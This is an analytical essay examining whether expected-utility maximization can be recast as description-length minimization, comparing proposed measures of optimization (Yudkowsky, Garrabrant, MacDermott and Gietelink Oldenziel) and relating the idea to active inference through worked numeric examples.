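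But the equivalence doesn't penalize a model for being long or irregular to specify. A librarian might want a million different books shelved in one particular random order. Specifying that order takes more than 18 million bits, yet with a list the librarian can understand the goal and carry it out perfectly. A penalty on long target models makes us slower to conclude that someone has such a goal, but the goal is just as real. Abel and colleagues mention Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, as one of the outside principles people use to decide which goals count. The length of the target model is an exact version of that principle, but Grünwald and Vitányi explain that no program can compute K for every input, so in practice we have to settle for rough estimates.

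Even with this premise, dxu's conclusion that usable encodings mostly agree doesn't follow. keith_wynroe objected that the prefix only limits how much description lengths can differ between two schemes. Suppose the translator in each direction is at most 100 bits long. One language might then describe goal A in 50 bits and goal B in 150, and the other might do the reverse. If we halve a goal's probability for each extra bit, A is 2^100 times as probable as B in one language, and B is 2^100 times as probable as A in the other. A 100-bit translator would be tiny compared with real software. Agreement is guaranteed only when the goals' description lengths differ by much more than the translator's length, so the reply works against wildly contrived goals but not in close cases.

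dxu thought that many of the troublesome goals are wildly contrived. The example was a deontological policy, one that follows rules about conduct regardless of the consequences. Recast as a criterion over whole histories of the universe, dxu estimated, it would take something like 2^(10^80) bits to describe. That is roughly what a complete table would need, with a separate entry for every possible arrangement of 10^80 two-state particles. But rules can be far shorter than their tables. "Histories in which this person never lies" may be hard to define precisely, but nobody would define it by listing the histories. keith_wynroe also doubted the estimate, and suggested that one could pick out some gerrymandered system that already exists without needing anywhere near that many bits.

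A length penalty does very little to rule out a rock at the foot of a hill. The goal "as low as possible" is about as short as goals get, and much shorter than anything the builders want. Counting the length of the model excludes codes tailored to a complicated accident, but it still allows the rock to have a goal. keith_wynroe was happy to concede the argument if it treats even random chunks of rock floating through space as similar enough, but considered the result trivial in that case.

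### One code, many starting points

Another reply to the triviality argument is to fix the code in advance and require the system to shorten descriptions from many starting points. Wentworth's 2021 definition already includes much of this. He defines an optimizer as something that takes in a setting of some variables and returns one that gives a shorter expected description, unless the original setting was already the best possible. It should do this for many initial settings.

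*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gives an example where requirements like these rule something out. A system moves through a series of states in discrete time steps. It knows the current state and exactly what each action will do. Value depends only on the final state. Wentworth shows that some policies can't be optimal for any assignment of values to the final states, except the trivial one that makes them all equal.

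The simplest such policy is to stay put when every state can be reached from every other. If the system starts in A, it stays there although it could have gone to B, so A must be worth at least as much as B. If it starts in B, it stays there too, so B must be worth at least as much as A. The two must therefore be worth the same, and so must every other pair. In terms of codes, the only target model that fits is one that gives all the final states the same length, even if we choose the model after watching the policy.

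In general, a policy fails in this way if inconsistent choices link all the final states. If it chooses X over Y from one starting point and Y over X from another, it can be optimal only if X and Y have equal value. If it does the same with Y and Z, all three must have equal value. Once such links connect every final state, the policy can be optimal only for a trivial goal that values them all equally. If the policy is only within some margin of the optimum, an inconsistent choice implies that the two values differ by at most about that margin.

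The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. If earlier steps can have rewards, we can reward the system for each thing it does, and every policy becomes optimal for some set of rewards. Steven Byrnes, a commenter on the post, pointed out that if the system always starts in the same place and no two routes lead to the same end, any path is the best way to reach its endpoint. Wentworth agreed. The rock on our hillside is such a case, since we watched it roll once from one place. It may also have had no alternatives in the theorem's sense, in which case its path was trivially optimal.

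How finely we distinguish the final states also matters. Another commenter imagined someone who goes to prize room A after entering by the front door and to prize room B after entering by the side door, though either door leads to both rooms. If the final states are only "in A" and "in B", this behavior is inconsistent, and the rooms must have equal code lengths. If the final state also includes the door used, there are four final states. With a utility of 1 for the two that actually occur, 0 for the other two, and α = 1, the code gives the actual outcomes 1.58 bits each and the alternatives 2.58 bits each. The behavior is now optimal, because routes that ended in the same state now end in different ones.

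The real world may keep such records of everything. Byrnes noted that physical laws preserve information, so a wish never to use one's little finger is technically also a wish about the exact positions and speeds of air molecules in 2050. He considered this irrelevant in practice, because as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same result. Counting the length of the goal doesn't exclude this one either, because a fairly short program could run the laws of physics backwards from 2050 and check whether the finger ever moved. Running it would be infeasible, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only a program's length, not its running time. To exclude such goals, we have to limit the state to things that somebody could observe.

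Wentworth answers the triviality objection by saying that coherence concerns utility over something specific, preferably something far from the system in space or time. He compares this to electric fields. Any electric field is possible with a suitable arrangement of charges, so the idea of a field alone excludes nothing. But only some fields are possible in a region without charges. Restricting what the utility is over can likewise make an empty claim informative. The theorem is about values, choices and reachable states, and replacing each value with a code length would change none of its steps.

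These restrictions don't separate agents from rocks, either. We can fix in advance a code that gives the shortest description to the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped valley, and a rock released anywhere on the sides will end up there. On a bumpy hillside, rocks get stuck in the first hollow they reach, so the same code fits some starting points and fails for others. Requiring one code to work for many starting points therefore rules out the bumpy hillside, but the valley still counts as a reliable compressor, along with the builders.

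## Do the bits measure how much optimization has happened?

A rock in a smooth valley and a team of builders may both count as compressors, but we still expect the builders to optimize more. If bits could measure how much more, they would be the common unit that utility lacks. Wentworth made roughly this claim in the comments on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, where he wrote that compression, unlike utility, gives "a meaningful sense" in which changes are large or small.

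### Ten times the bits, the same choices

Multiplying the three states' utilities of 0, 1 and 2 by ten doesn't change the agent's choices, but it changes the target model a great deal. With α = 1, the powers of 2 go from 1, 2 and 4 to 1, 1,024 and 1,048,576.

| State | Original utility | Code length in bits | Utility times ten | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 2.81 | 0 | 20.001 |
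| Middle | 1 | 1.81 | 10 | 10.001 |
| Best | 2 | 0.81 | 20 | 0.001 |

Someone who turns the worst state into the best saves 2 bits under the first code and 20 under the second, although the person, the preferences and the world are the same. Raising α from 1 to 10 would have the same effect.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a unit that would do for optimization what Claude Shannon's bits did for information. They examined Wentworth's proposal and found that the equivalence is as strong as possible. With α = 1, which they assumed, each extra bit saved is just an extra unit of expected utility. This was a problem for their purposes, because rescaling the utility function rescales the supposed amount of optimization by the same factor.

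A commenter on their post suggested that real systems probably don't always pick the best option, and may instead choose at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with utility. The absolute scale of the utilities would then matter, because it determines how reliably the system chooses well. Another commenter asked where we would get the scale. For a chooser of exactly this kind, we can calculate it from the choice frequencies. If someone picks the best state twice as often as the middle one, the utility gap between them is 1 bit, and if they pick it 1,024 times as often, the gap is 10 bits. This makes α measurable, but α measures how consistently someone chooses. A very consistent person choosing between two flavors of ice cream would have a gap of many bits, even though the choice would hardly change the world.

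### Six requirements for a measure

Three months later, *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) proposed six formal requirements for a good measure of optimization. The measure takes three inputs: a baseline distribution B, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if nobody optimizes; the outcome distribution of an action; and a utility function over finitely many outcomes.

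1. Continuity: the measure doesn't jump when the inputs change gradually.
2. Scale invariance: multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Shift invariance: adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: of two actions, the one with higher expected utility has the higher score.
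6. Convex-linearity: if a coin decides between two actions, the score of the coin flip is the average of their scores, and likewise for other odds.

They also informally required the measure to be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure might lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, as information does for probability. A weird one is brittle, for example because an outcome that never happens can change everyone's score.

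Their Proposition 1 says that a measure meets the six formal requirements exactly when it is the expectation of a rescaled version of the utility function, shifted so that the baseline scores zero. We can write any such measure as

score(a) = [EU(a) − EU(B)] / s,

where EU(B) is the expected utility under the baseline and s is a positive unit. The unit may depend on the baseline and the preferences, but not on the action. It has to stretch along with the utilities, so that multiplying them all by ten multiplies s by ten as well.

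Convex-linearity means that we can score each outcome separately and average the scores over the action's outcome distribution. The two invariance requirements make these scores depend only on the preferences, not on which utility function we use to represent them. By strict monotonicity, the average score ranks all distributions in the same order as expected utility does. The scores are therefore a utility function for the same preferences, so they must be a rescaled and shifted version of the original one. The zero requirement then determines the constant. Conversely, any formula of this kind meets all six requirements, as long as s varies continuously.

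In Wentworth's formulation, an action saves α[EU(a) − EU(B)] bits compared with the baseline. This measure meets every requirement except scale invariance. By Proposition 1, making it scale-invariant while keeping the other requirements gives expected utility in another unit.

The proposition needs an exception for an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes. If we keep halving an agent's utilities, scale invariance keeps each action's score the same while the utilities approach equality. In the limit, where all utilities are equal, every action leaves expected utility unchanged and must score zero. By continuity, every action must then have scored zero from the start, which contradicts strict monotonicity. So no measure meets all six requirements as literally stated. Excluding complete indifference removes this problem and preserves the proposition's intended meaning.

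It doesn't specify which unit to use. Suppose the baseline gives the worst state a probability of 1/2, the middle state 3/8 and the best state 1/8, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 as before. The baseline's expected utility is then 0.625, and an action that guarantees the middle state gains 0.375. If the unit is the distance from the worst utility to the best, this action scores 0.19. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested two other units. One is the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which makes the score 0.54. The other, for utilities with a maximum, is the distance from the baseline's expected utility to that maximum. This makes the score 0.27, meaning that the action achieves 27% of the possible improvement. None of these scores is in bits. The score of 0.19 is also weird in the sense above, because adding an outcome that never occurs, with a utility of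 −98, lowers it to less than 0.004.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel leave open whether a cleverer choice of unit could be interesting, but call their result "moderately strong evidence" against that possibility. Whatever the unit, a measure taken from a single baseline ranks actions in the same order as expected utility and preserves the ratios between their gains. The unit can therefore matter only when we compare different goals or different baselines.

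They think the most promising next step is to consider several acts of optimization in a row. One of their suggestions is that the score for going from a first distribution to a third should be the sum of the scores for the two steps. Combined with the other six requirements, this would narrow the choice of score even further. The second step has a different baseline from the first, and the scores add up correctly in general only if both steps use the same unit, so the unit could no longer depend on the baseline.

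### Measuring against what would have happened anyway

Another approach is to measure how unlikely the result would have been without an optimizer. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed adding up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that total, so a probability of one in eight gives 3 bits. This requires only a preference ordering, not utilities. To score an action with uncertain results, we average the scores of its outcomes.

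MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also report a suggestion by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, which starts from how far an action disturbs the world. The action's score is the smallest divergence D(B‖P) from the baseline B to any distribution P whose expected utility is at least as high as the action's. An action that disturbs the world greatly for a slight improvement therefore gets credit only for the slight disturbance that would have been enough. If the action makes things worse than the baseline, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest divergence needed to get from the action's result back to something as good as the baseline.

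Here are both measures for the baseline above, next to the bits saved under the target model.

| Result | Expected utility | Bits saved, α = 1 | Bits saved, utilities times ten | Yudkowsky | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the baseline | 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Middle state for certain | 1 | 0.375 | 3.75 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Best state for certain | 2 | 1.375 | 13.75 | 3 | Infinite |
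| Worst state for certain | 0 | −0.625 | −6.25 | 0 | −0.54 |

The last two columns stay the same if we multiply the utilities by ten. Yudkowsky's measure gives the middle state 1 bit, because the baseline probability of that state or better is 1/2, and the best state 3 bits, because its baseline probability is 1/8. Garrabrant's measure gives the middle state 0.17 bits, which is the divergence between the baseline and the nearest distribution that is as good as a guaranteed middle state. That distribution moves only 3/16 of the probability from the worst state to the best, giving the three states probabilities of 5/16, 3/8 and 5/16.

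The score is infinite because the divergence puts the baseline first, and the only distribution as good as a guaranteed best state rules out states that the baseline allows. The score also becomes very large as expected utility approaches that of a guaranteed best state. For example, an expected utility of 1.99 scores about 5.8 bits. If we put the baseline second instead, a guaranteed best state scores 3 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure, but the score would be infinite in other cases, such as when someone achieves a result to which the baseline gives zero probability. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that there are other ways to measure disturbance.

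Garrabrant's measure lacks only convex-linearity. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent guarantees the middle state or leaves the baseline alone. Averaging the scores of 0.17 and 0 would give 0.09 bits, but the measure gives 0.05. Small improvements get disproportionately low scores. As a result, we can't break the score down into scores for individual outcomes, although the analogy with information theory would lead us to want that.

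Yudkowsky's measure satisfies convex-linearity and both kinds of invariance but fails the other three requirements. It isn't zero when expected utility is unchanged, since the baseline scores 0.75 bits. It also isn't continuous. If we gradually raise the utility of the worst state to that of the middle one, the score for a guaranteed middle state stays at 1 bit until the two are equal, then drops to 0. Finally, it isn't monotonic. A coin flip between the worst and best states scores 1.5 bits, while the guaranteed middle state scores 1, and these scores stay the same even if the middle state has a utility of 1.5, which makes it the better choice.

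MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to make Yudkowsky's measure sensitive to utilities. They measured each utility from that of the worst outcome, then calculated the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one being scored. For the best state, the share is 0.25 out of 0.625, or 1.32 bits. They rejected this version because they said an irrelevant terrible outcome could make the score arbitrarily low. But under their formula, adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises the best state's score to almost exactly 3 bits, and as the added outcome gets worse, the measure approaches Yudkowsky's original one. Their objection still holds after this correction, because an outcome that can't happen more than doubles the score.

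### Should a measure of optimization depend on utility?

Whether these failures matter depends on what we want to measure. Alex Altair argues in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) that optimization is only a system's movement up an ordering of states. Agents need utilities to choose between gambles, but a ball rolling into a basin optimizes without making such choices. On this view, Yudkowsky's measure doesn't need to follow expected utility.

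Altair's example is three coin flips, where more heads are better. Three heads score 3 bits, because only one of the eight possible sequences has three heads. Two heads score 1 bit, because four of the eight have at least two, and one head scores 0.19 bits. He also defines relative optimization as the difference between the scores of two states, so going from one head to two scores 0.81 bits. This solves the problem of positive scores for doing nothing, since a system that stays in the same state gets a relative score of zero.

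Besides setting a zero point, the baseline probabilities turn positions in the ordering into numbers that we can add up. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) points out that an ordering alone doesn't let us average a system's performance over time. We can only pick out something like the worst, best or median moment. The post mentions Altair's measures as a way around this limit because they provide numbers that can be added.

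A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* gave another reason to question strict monotonicity. Suppose someone wants money, and could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity implies that taking it involves more optimization, although the robbery is surely harder. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization, and that a difficult way to make less money isn't very impressive. But difficulty and usefulness are different quantities, and expected utility already measures usefulness.

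Both baseline measures also require someone to say what would have happened otherwise. In an example from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a robot tidies a room that would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it, so the robot gets 11 bits. If we had put that chance at 1 in 2, the robot would get 1 bit for the same work. Altair had already worried about how to set the baseline in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). We could remove the matter that makes up the optimizer or leave it there doing nothing, but it is unclear what either would mean for evolution or a forest fire. A commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise, and Altair objected that noise can be very destructive. A car with random inputs jerks around and hits things, while a car with no inputs sits still, so the same driver would score much higher against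 the random baseline.

With an agreed baseline, though, Yudkowsky's measure allows comparisons between agents that Wentworth's bits don't. We can say that a builder achieved a one-in-a-thousand result and a chess player a one-in-a-million result, without comparing how much each of them cares. The measure compares results, not ability or effort. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one, who would get different scores despite being equally capable. Similarly, if one of two adjacent buttons brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco, pressing the first takes no more effort but is worth far more bits.

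### A large target and a heavy rock

Wentworth's claim about large and small changes was part of an exchange with the commenter localdeity, who began by imagining a world with 2^100 possible states. An agent dislikes a quarter of them, chosen at random, and likes the rest equally. Specifying a state takes 100 bits if it can be any state, and 99.58 bits if it must be one the agent likes. So satisfying the agent completely saves only 0.42 bits, even though expected utility may rise by any amount. localdeity concluded that the title of Wentworth's post was wrong in general, or true only in a sense that couldn't imply much.

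Wentworth replied that this was "a feature, not a bug". An agent that likes three quarters of all possible worlds shouldn't need much optimization to get one it likes. The small number of bits is also useful information for anyone making a deal with this agent, because satisfying it is likely to rule out very little of what they want.

This is a good argument, but it concerns a different quantity from the one in Wentworth's definition of an optimizer. The figure of 0.42 bits comes from comparing two codes, one for all the states and one for only the liked states, while his definition uses the same code throughout. If we build the target model from utilities of 0 and 1, going from an even spread over all the states to a guaranteed liked state saves α/4 bits, which is 0.25 for α = 1 and 2.5 for α = 10. The 0.42 bits are Yudkowsky's measure with every state equally likely in the baseline. The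 chance of doing this well was 3/4, and −log₂(3/4) is about 0.42. That number doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, so Wentworth can call the change small on the basis of Yudkowsky's measure, but not on the basis of his own target model.

localdeity answered that utilities have more structure than the count reflects. Suppose half of the liked states have a utility of 1 and the other half 2. The disliked states could have a utility of 0, −100 or −10^100, and these utility functions represent different preferences. Yet reaching one of the best states is worth 1.42 bits in every case, however terrible the alternatives are.

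The number of bits also doesn't track effort. Typing 100 digits of one's choice picks out one possibility in 10^100, which is about 332 bits. Amassing exactly a trillion dollars picks out one of the whole-dollar amounts up to a trillion, which is only about 40 bits, but it is enormously harder than typing the digits.

localdeity's last example of this kind is a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and ten heavy rocks to put in them. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another in the left column, and a third in the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable, there are about 17 trillion ways to arrange them, so each of the three people wants one particular arrangement, worth 44 bits. But filling the top row takes a lot more lifting than filling the bottom row, and the left column is in between.

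Wentworth replied that we care about lifting because energy is limited and has many uses. Energy used to put rocks in the top row could have served the agent's goals elsewhere, so it plays the part that money usually plays in coherence theorems. A description of only the rocks' positions leaves out the energy and its other uses. If we include the rest of the world, using energy that could have shortened descriptions elsewhere implicitly adds bits, and putting rocks in the top row adds more of them. He compared this to thermodynamics, where temperature determines how much entropy we give up by putting energy into one subsystem instead of another.

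This explains why the top row is a worse trade, but it relies on opportunity cost, which works just as well in units of utility. The value of energy in bits depends on how much the agent wants the other things it could use that energy for, so it contains the same free α. Including the whole world also means we are no longer asking how much someone optimized the rocks.

localdeity's rejoinder took the thermodynamics literally. A charged battery can be in relatively few states, and when we use it, its energy usually ends up as waste heat, which can be in very many. If someone uses the battery to power a robot that turns a huge stone die to a chosen side, the world as a whole ends up with more possible states than if they had left the battery alone, even though the first choice costs more. Yudkowsky's 2008 post already had an answer to this part. We care about the die and not about the exact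 motions of the air, so a measure relative to our preferences needn't count the disorder in the air against us. With six equally likely sides, the die is worth 2.6 bits, whatever happens to the heat.

That answer doesn't help with localdeity's other case, in which someone spends the same energy arranging 1,000 smaller dice. The result then measures about 2,585 bits, a thousand times as many. These bits measure how improbable a result is, which has no fixed relation to the energy spent producing it.

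### How many states are there?

The count also depends on how finely we divide the world into states. Finer division doesn't change the differences between code lengths, but it changes the probabilities in the target model. In the three-state example, the best state has a probability of 4/7, or 57%. Suppose we divide it into four versions that the agent likes equally, such as houses with front doors of different colors. The powers of 2 are then 1 for the worst state, 2 for the middle one and 4 for each of the four houses. These add up to 19, so the four houses together have a probability of 16/19, or 84%. If we divide the worst state into four versions instead, the total is 10, and the worst and best outcomes each have a probability of 40%. With a million versions of the worst state, the target model assigns nearly all its probability to the worst outcome.

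The agent's preferences and choices are the same in all these cases, so the target model's probability for a broad description, such as "the house gets built", doesn't measure how much anyone wants a house. It also depends on how many different states fit the description.

Yudkowsky's measure has the same weakness if we get the baseline by counting states, which he allows when there are finitely many. Suppose we look more closely at the states that localdeity's agent dislikes and find that each is really nine states. The agent likes as many states as before, but they now make up a quarter of the total instead of three quarters. Reaching a state the agent likes now counts as 2 bits of optimization instead of 0.42, though neither the agent nor the world has changed.

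A baseline based on evidence about what would otherwise happen doesn't have this problem. If a lot has a 50% chance of staying full of lumber, it still has that chance after we distinguish a thousand kinds of pile, because their probabilities add up to 50%. With such a baseline, Yudkowsky's and Garrabrant's scores stay the same however finely we divide the piles.

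## Does maximizing utility make the world resemble a model?

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth wanted the recasting to provide more than a unit of measurement. He says that, on this view, maximizing expected utility amounts to "trying to make the world look like a particular model". But if we measure resemblance by KL divergence, a utility maximizer will often reject a perfect match to the model. The claim sounds right in the house example because the builders' lot ends up looking the way their target model describes.

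### Noise and mismatch

The average code length of an action with outcome distribution P is the cross-entropy −Σ P(x) log₂ M2(x). Subtracting and adding Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) splits it in two:

−Σ P(x) log₂ M2(x) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) + Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/M2(x)] = H(P) + D(P‖M2).

The first term measures noise and the second mismatch, so Wentworth describes maximizing utility as two jobs: reducing noise and making the world look like M2. (His post puts the two distributions in the divergence in the wrong order, as the commenter Leon Lang suspected. The order here is the one the algebra gives.)

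Here is the split for the three states with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, whose target probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

| Outcome | Expected utility | Entropy | Divergence | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst state for certain | 0 | 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Middle state for certain | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Coin flip between worst and best | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| Exact match to the target model | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |
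| Best state for certain | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Guaranteeing the best state gives a total of 0.81 bits, all of it divergence, because the target model assigns that state a probability of only 4/7. Matching the target exactly gives zero divergence but 1.38 bits of entropy. The utility maximizer therefore guarantees the best state, whereas an agent that cared only about resembling the target would match it and end up in the worst state one time in seven.

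The other half of Wentworth's description, reducing noise, doesn't hold on its own either. Going from the worst state for certain to an exact match adds 1.38 bits of entropy, yet it shortens the average code and raises expected utility. A commenter called tailcalled gave a more realistic case. Someone speeds up a slow program on a server, and a wide range of other tasks immediately uses the freed capacity. The server's activity is now more varied, but the average code can still get shorter if the target model gives a clogged server a long code, however simple the clogged state is. (Wentworth replied that the thing to compress in this case would be the program's running time, not the whole machine.)

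Another commenter objected that an agent with complete control would always choose one state for certain, so "it's all about the entropy term". Wentworth answered that the divergence determines which state it chooses. The table supports his answer, since all three certain outcomes have an entropy of 0 and only their divergences differ. Wentworth agreed, though, that the agent isn't trying to balance the two terms.

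### What a divergence minimizer would choose

Since code length equals a constant minus α times expected utility, we can write the divergence as

D(P‖M2) = constant − α·EU − H(P).

An agent that minimizes the divergence therefore treats every bit of entropy as worth 1/α units of utility. With α = 1, this agent is indifferent between the best state for certain and a coin flip between the best and worst states, since both have a divergence of 0.81 bits. It prefers a gamble with a three-in-four chance of the best state and a one-in-four chance of the worst, which has a divergence of only 0.50 bits. That gamble is an even mixture of the first two options. No utility function can represent a preference for a mixture over both of the options it mixes, because the mixture's expected utility always lies between theirs.

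The scale factor also starts to matter. Multiplying α by ten doesn't change what a utility maximizer chooses, but it makes the divergence of the coin flip about 9 bits and that of the guaranteed best state almost 0, so the divergence minimizer is no longer indifferent between the two. To predict its choices, we need to know α as well as the preferences that a utility function represents.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) separate the same two goals in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*. They call maximizing the average log probability under a desired distribution an "evidence objective", and minimizing the divergence from that distribution a "divergence objective". In their simulation, the desired distribution has two humps, centered on 1 and 4. The evidence objective produces an extremely sharp spike at the highest point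 of the desired distribution, while the divergence objective reproduces both humps almost exactly. The two objectives coincide only in the limit where the desired distribution is itself a sharp peak, as happens when α is very large and one state is best.

Millidge and colleagues think some human behavior fits the divergence objective better. When people choose repeatedly between an option that pays off 90% of the time and one that pays off 10% of the time, they often pick the worse option about one time in ten, although always picking the better one would earn more. This is called probability matching, and the extra exploration may be useful when payoffs change. But the explanation requires a target that gives the better option a probability of 90%. A target built from the average payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1 with α = 1 gives it only 64%. Reaching 90% requires an α of about 4, and the theory gives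 no reason why people should have that value.

The intuition that a short code means a close match comes from ordinary statistics, where the data are fixed. Their entropy is therefore constant, so the model with the shortest average code also has the smallest divergence from the data. Wentworth's agent changes the world rather than the model, which Lang compared to "inverse generative modeling". This can also change the world's entropy, so the world with the shortest average code may not be the one that matches the model most closely.

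### When every action is equally noisy

Maximizing expected utility and minimizing divergence from the target model favor the same action if every available action leads to the same entropy. For example, if an archer's arrows scatter by the same amount wherever she aims, the aim with the highest expected utility also has the smallest divergence from her target model. The same is true if the outcome of every action is certain, because the entropy is then always 0. In that case, the best match is the state with the highest target probability.

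Wentworth suggests thermodynamics as a source of such cases, since we often can't reduce entropy. But a lower limit on entropy isn't enough, because draining localdeity's battery still produces more thermodynamic entropy than leaving it charged. For the entropy to be the same whatever anyone does, we would have to describe a closed system down to the exact state of every particle. Reversible physical laws never merge two such states into one, so they preserve the entropy of a distribution over them.

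### Recording the dice

Where the entropy does vary, Wentworth makes it constant by adding the sources of randomness to the description of the world. Suppose we can let either a coin flip or a die roll determine some variable. The coin would give it 1 bit of entropy and the die 2.58. If both are thrown either way and the description includes both results, the total entropy is 3.58 bits whichever one we use. In the new target model, the added results are uniformly random and independent of everything else.

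To apply this to the three states, suppose the agent has a random seed, a number from 1 to 7 with all values equally likely. It can ignore the seed and guarantee the best state, or it can use the seed to match the target, choosing the worst state if the number is 1, the middle state if it is 2 or 3, and the best state if it is 4 or more. The seed determines the outcome in both cases, so the entropy of seed and outcome together is always log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The new target model gives each combination the old probability of the outcome times 1/7. This adds 2.81 bits to both code lengths, and subtracting the entropy removes the same amount, so the new divergences equal the old code lengths.

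| Option | Old divergence | Outcome's dependence on the seed | New divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best state for certain | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Exact match to the old target | 0 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

The repaired ranking agrees with expected utility. But the second option still matches the old target perfectly on the variable the agent cares about. Its extra 1.38 bits are the mutual information between seed and outcome, which is the average number of bits that knowing one gives us about the other. In the new target, outcomes are random in the right proportions but independent of the seed. No action can achieve this, because the seed is the only source of randomness. Guaranteeing the best state comes closest, at a distance of 0.81 bits.

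So a utility maximizer makes the world look as much as possible like M2, provided that "the world" includes the dice and that under M2 the dice don't matter. This loses much of the original picture's appeal, because someone who hears that builders make a building lot resemble a model will think of the lot, not of whether its condition depends on a random number.

Edouard Harris wrote out a more general version in the comments, and Wentworth confirmed it. In this version, the added variable is independent of the original one and is uniform under the new target. For the total entropy to stay fixed, the added variable must become less random whenever the original becomes more random, although Harris doesn't list this condition separately. In our example, the added variable could be uniform over seven values if the agent guarantees the best state, and would need 1.38 bits less entropy if the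 agent matches the target. The new divergences are again 0.81 and 1.38, but this time the penalty comes from the added variable not being uniform. Unlike the seed, this variable needn't correspond to anything in the agent's situation, because its purpose is to keep the total entropy fixed.

Added variables can also make the divergence irrelevant. We can attach two fair coin flips to the worst state, one to the middle state and none to the best. The average entropy of the flips given the state is then 2 minus the expected utility, so maximizing utility is the same as minimizing this noise, and we don't need a target model. If we may add whatever variables we like, we can describe the same choices as pure matching or as pure noise reduction, so we can't learn from either description what the agent is really doing.

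### Friston's agents

Wentworth guessed at the end of his post that Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind the free energy principle, had already said all this. In active inference, Friston's theory of action, an agent acts to make its observations fit a built-in preference distribution. Matt MacDermott confirmed much of the guess in the comments. One term of Friston's objective is exactly Wentworth's average code length, and Friston often constructs the preference distribution by exponentiating a utility function and normalizing the result. MacDermott also posted a slide from one of Friston's talks, in which leaving out the objective's other term gives expected utility.

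That objective is the expected free energy, which the agent tries to make as low as possible. If M is the preference distribution over observations o, we can write it as

G(a) = −Σ P_a(o) log₂ M(o) − I_a,

where I_a is the expected information gain, the average number of bits that the observations reveal about the hidden state of the environment. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes this gain as an intrinsic objective, meaning that the agent wants information even if it has no use for it. Suppose it could look at a hidden coin that affects nothing else, and had no preference about what it would see. The look reveals 1 bit, so the agent would give up as much as 1/α units of utility for it. An expected utility maximizer would give up nothing.

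If the agent can always see the state of its environment, each observation removes all uncertainty about the state, so the information gain equals the entropy of the outcome. Subtracting that entropy from the cross-entropy leaves the divergence D(P‖M). *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) defines expected free energy this way for fully visible environments. Friston's agent is then the divergence minimizer from the three-state example. Wentworth's phrase about making the world look like a model describes this agent literally, and better than it describes the utility maximizers he had in mind.

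This is also a change within active inference. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, an early statement of the theory, says that acting on one's expectations keeps the entropy of one's states low. That fits a cross-entropy, which penalizes entropy. The expected free energy cancels some or all of that penalty, so Kuhn describes the agent as keeping its future options open.

The difference between the two kinds of agent depends on how much there is to learn. Millidge and colleagues show that expected free energy bounds their evidence and divergence objectives only under certain conditions. They expect it to converge to the evidence objective, which is expected utility, as the agent learns an ultimately deterministic environment. All three objectives then agree, because nothing is left to learn and no outcome is uncertain.

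### Does active inference include expected utility?

Some proponents of active inference hold that expected utility theory is a special case of it. Kuhn tests this claim with a paraglider choosing between two mountains. One path offers a 60% chance of reaching a height of 1 km, and the other a 40% chance of reaching 1.5 km. Failure on either path leaves the paraglider in a chasm at a height of 0, so the average height is 0.6 km for both. Kuhn's active inference agent is indifferent, while a risk-averse utility maximizer, for whom each extra meter matters less than the one before, prefers the safer mountain.

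This example shows less than it seems to. Both gambles have one outcome with a 60% chance and one with a 40% chance, so they have the same entropy, and minimizing divergence must agree with maximizing utility if both agents start from the same utilities. The two agents disagree here only because Kuhn builds one agent's preferences directly from the heights and gives the other a curved utility function of height. Kuhn recognizes that active inference could avoid the difference by accepting utility functions that vary between agents, but thinks this fits poorly with the theory's physicalist outlook.

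On a third mountain, with a perfectly safe path to 1.2 km, the objectives themselves would lead to different choices. Kuhn measures height in kilometers and uses natural logarithms, so the first gamble gets 0.6 for its average height and 0.67 for its entropy, a total of 1.27, while the safe climb gets only 1.2. The active inference agent would turn down a certain 1.2 km for a gamble that can reach 1 km at best. If we measured the heights in meters, the scores would be 600.67 and 1,200, and the agent would take the safe path. Changing the unit of height would not affect a utility maximizer's choice.

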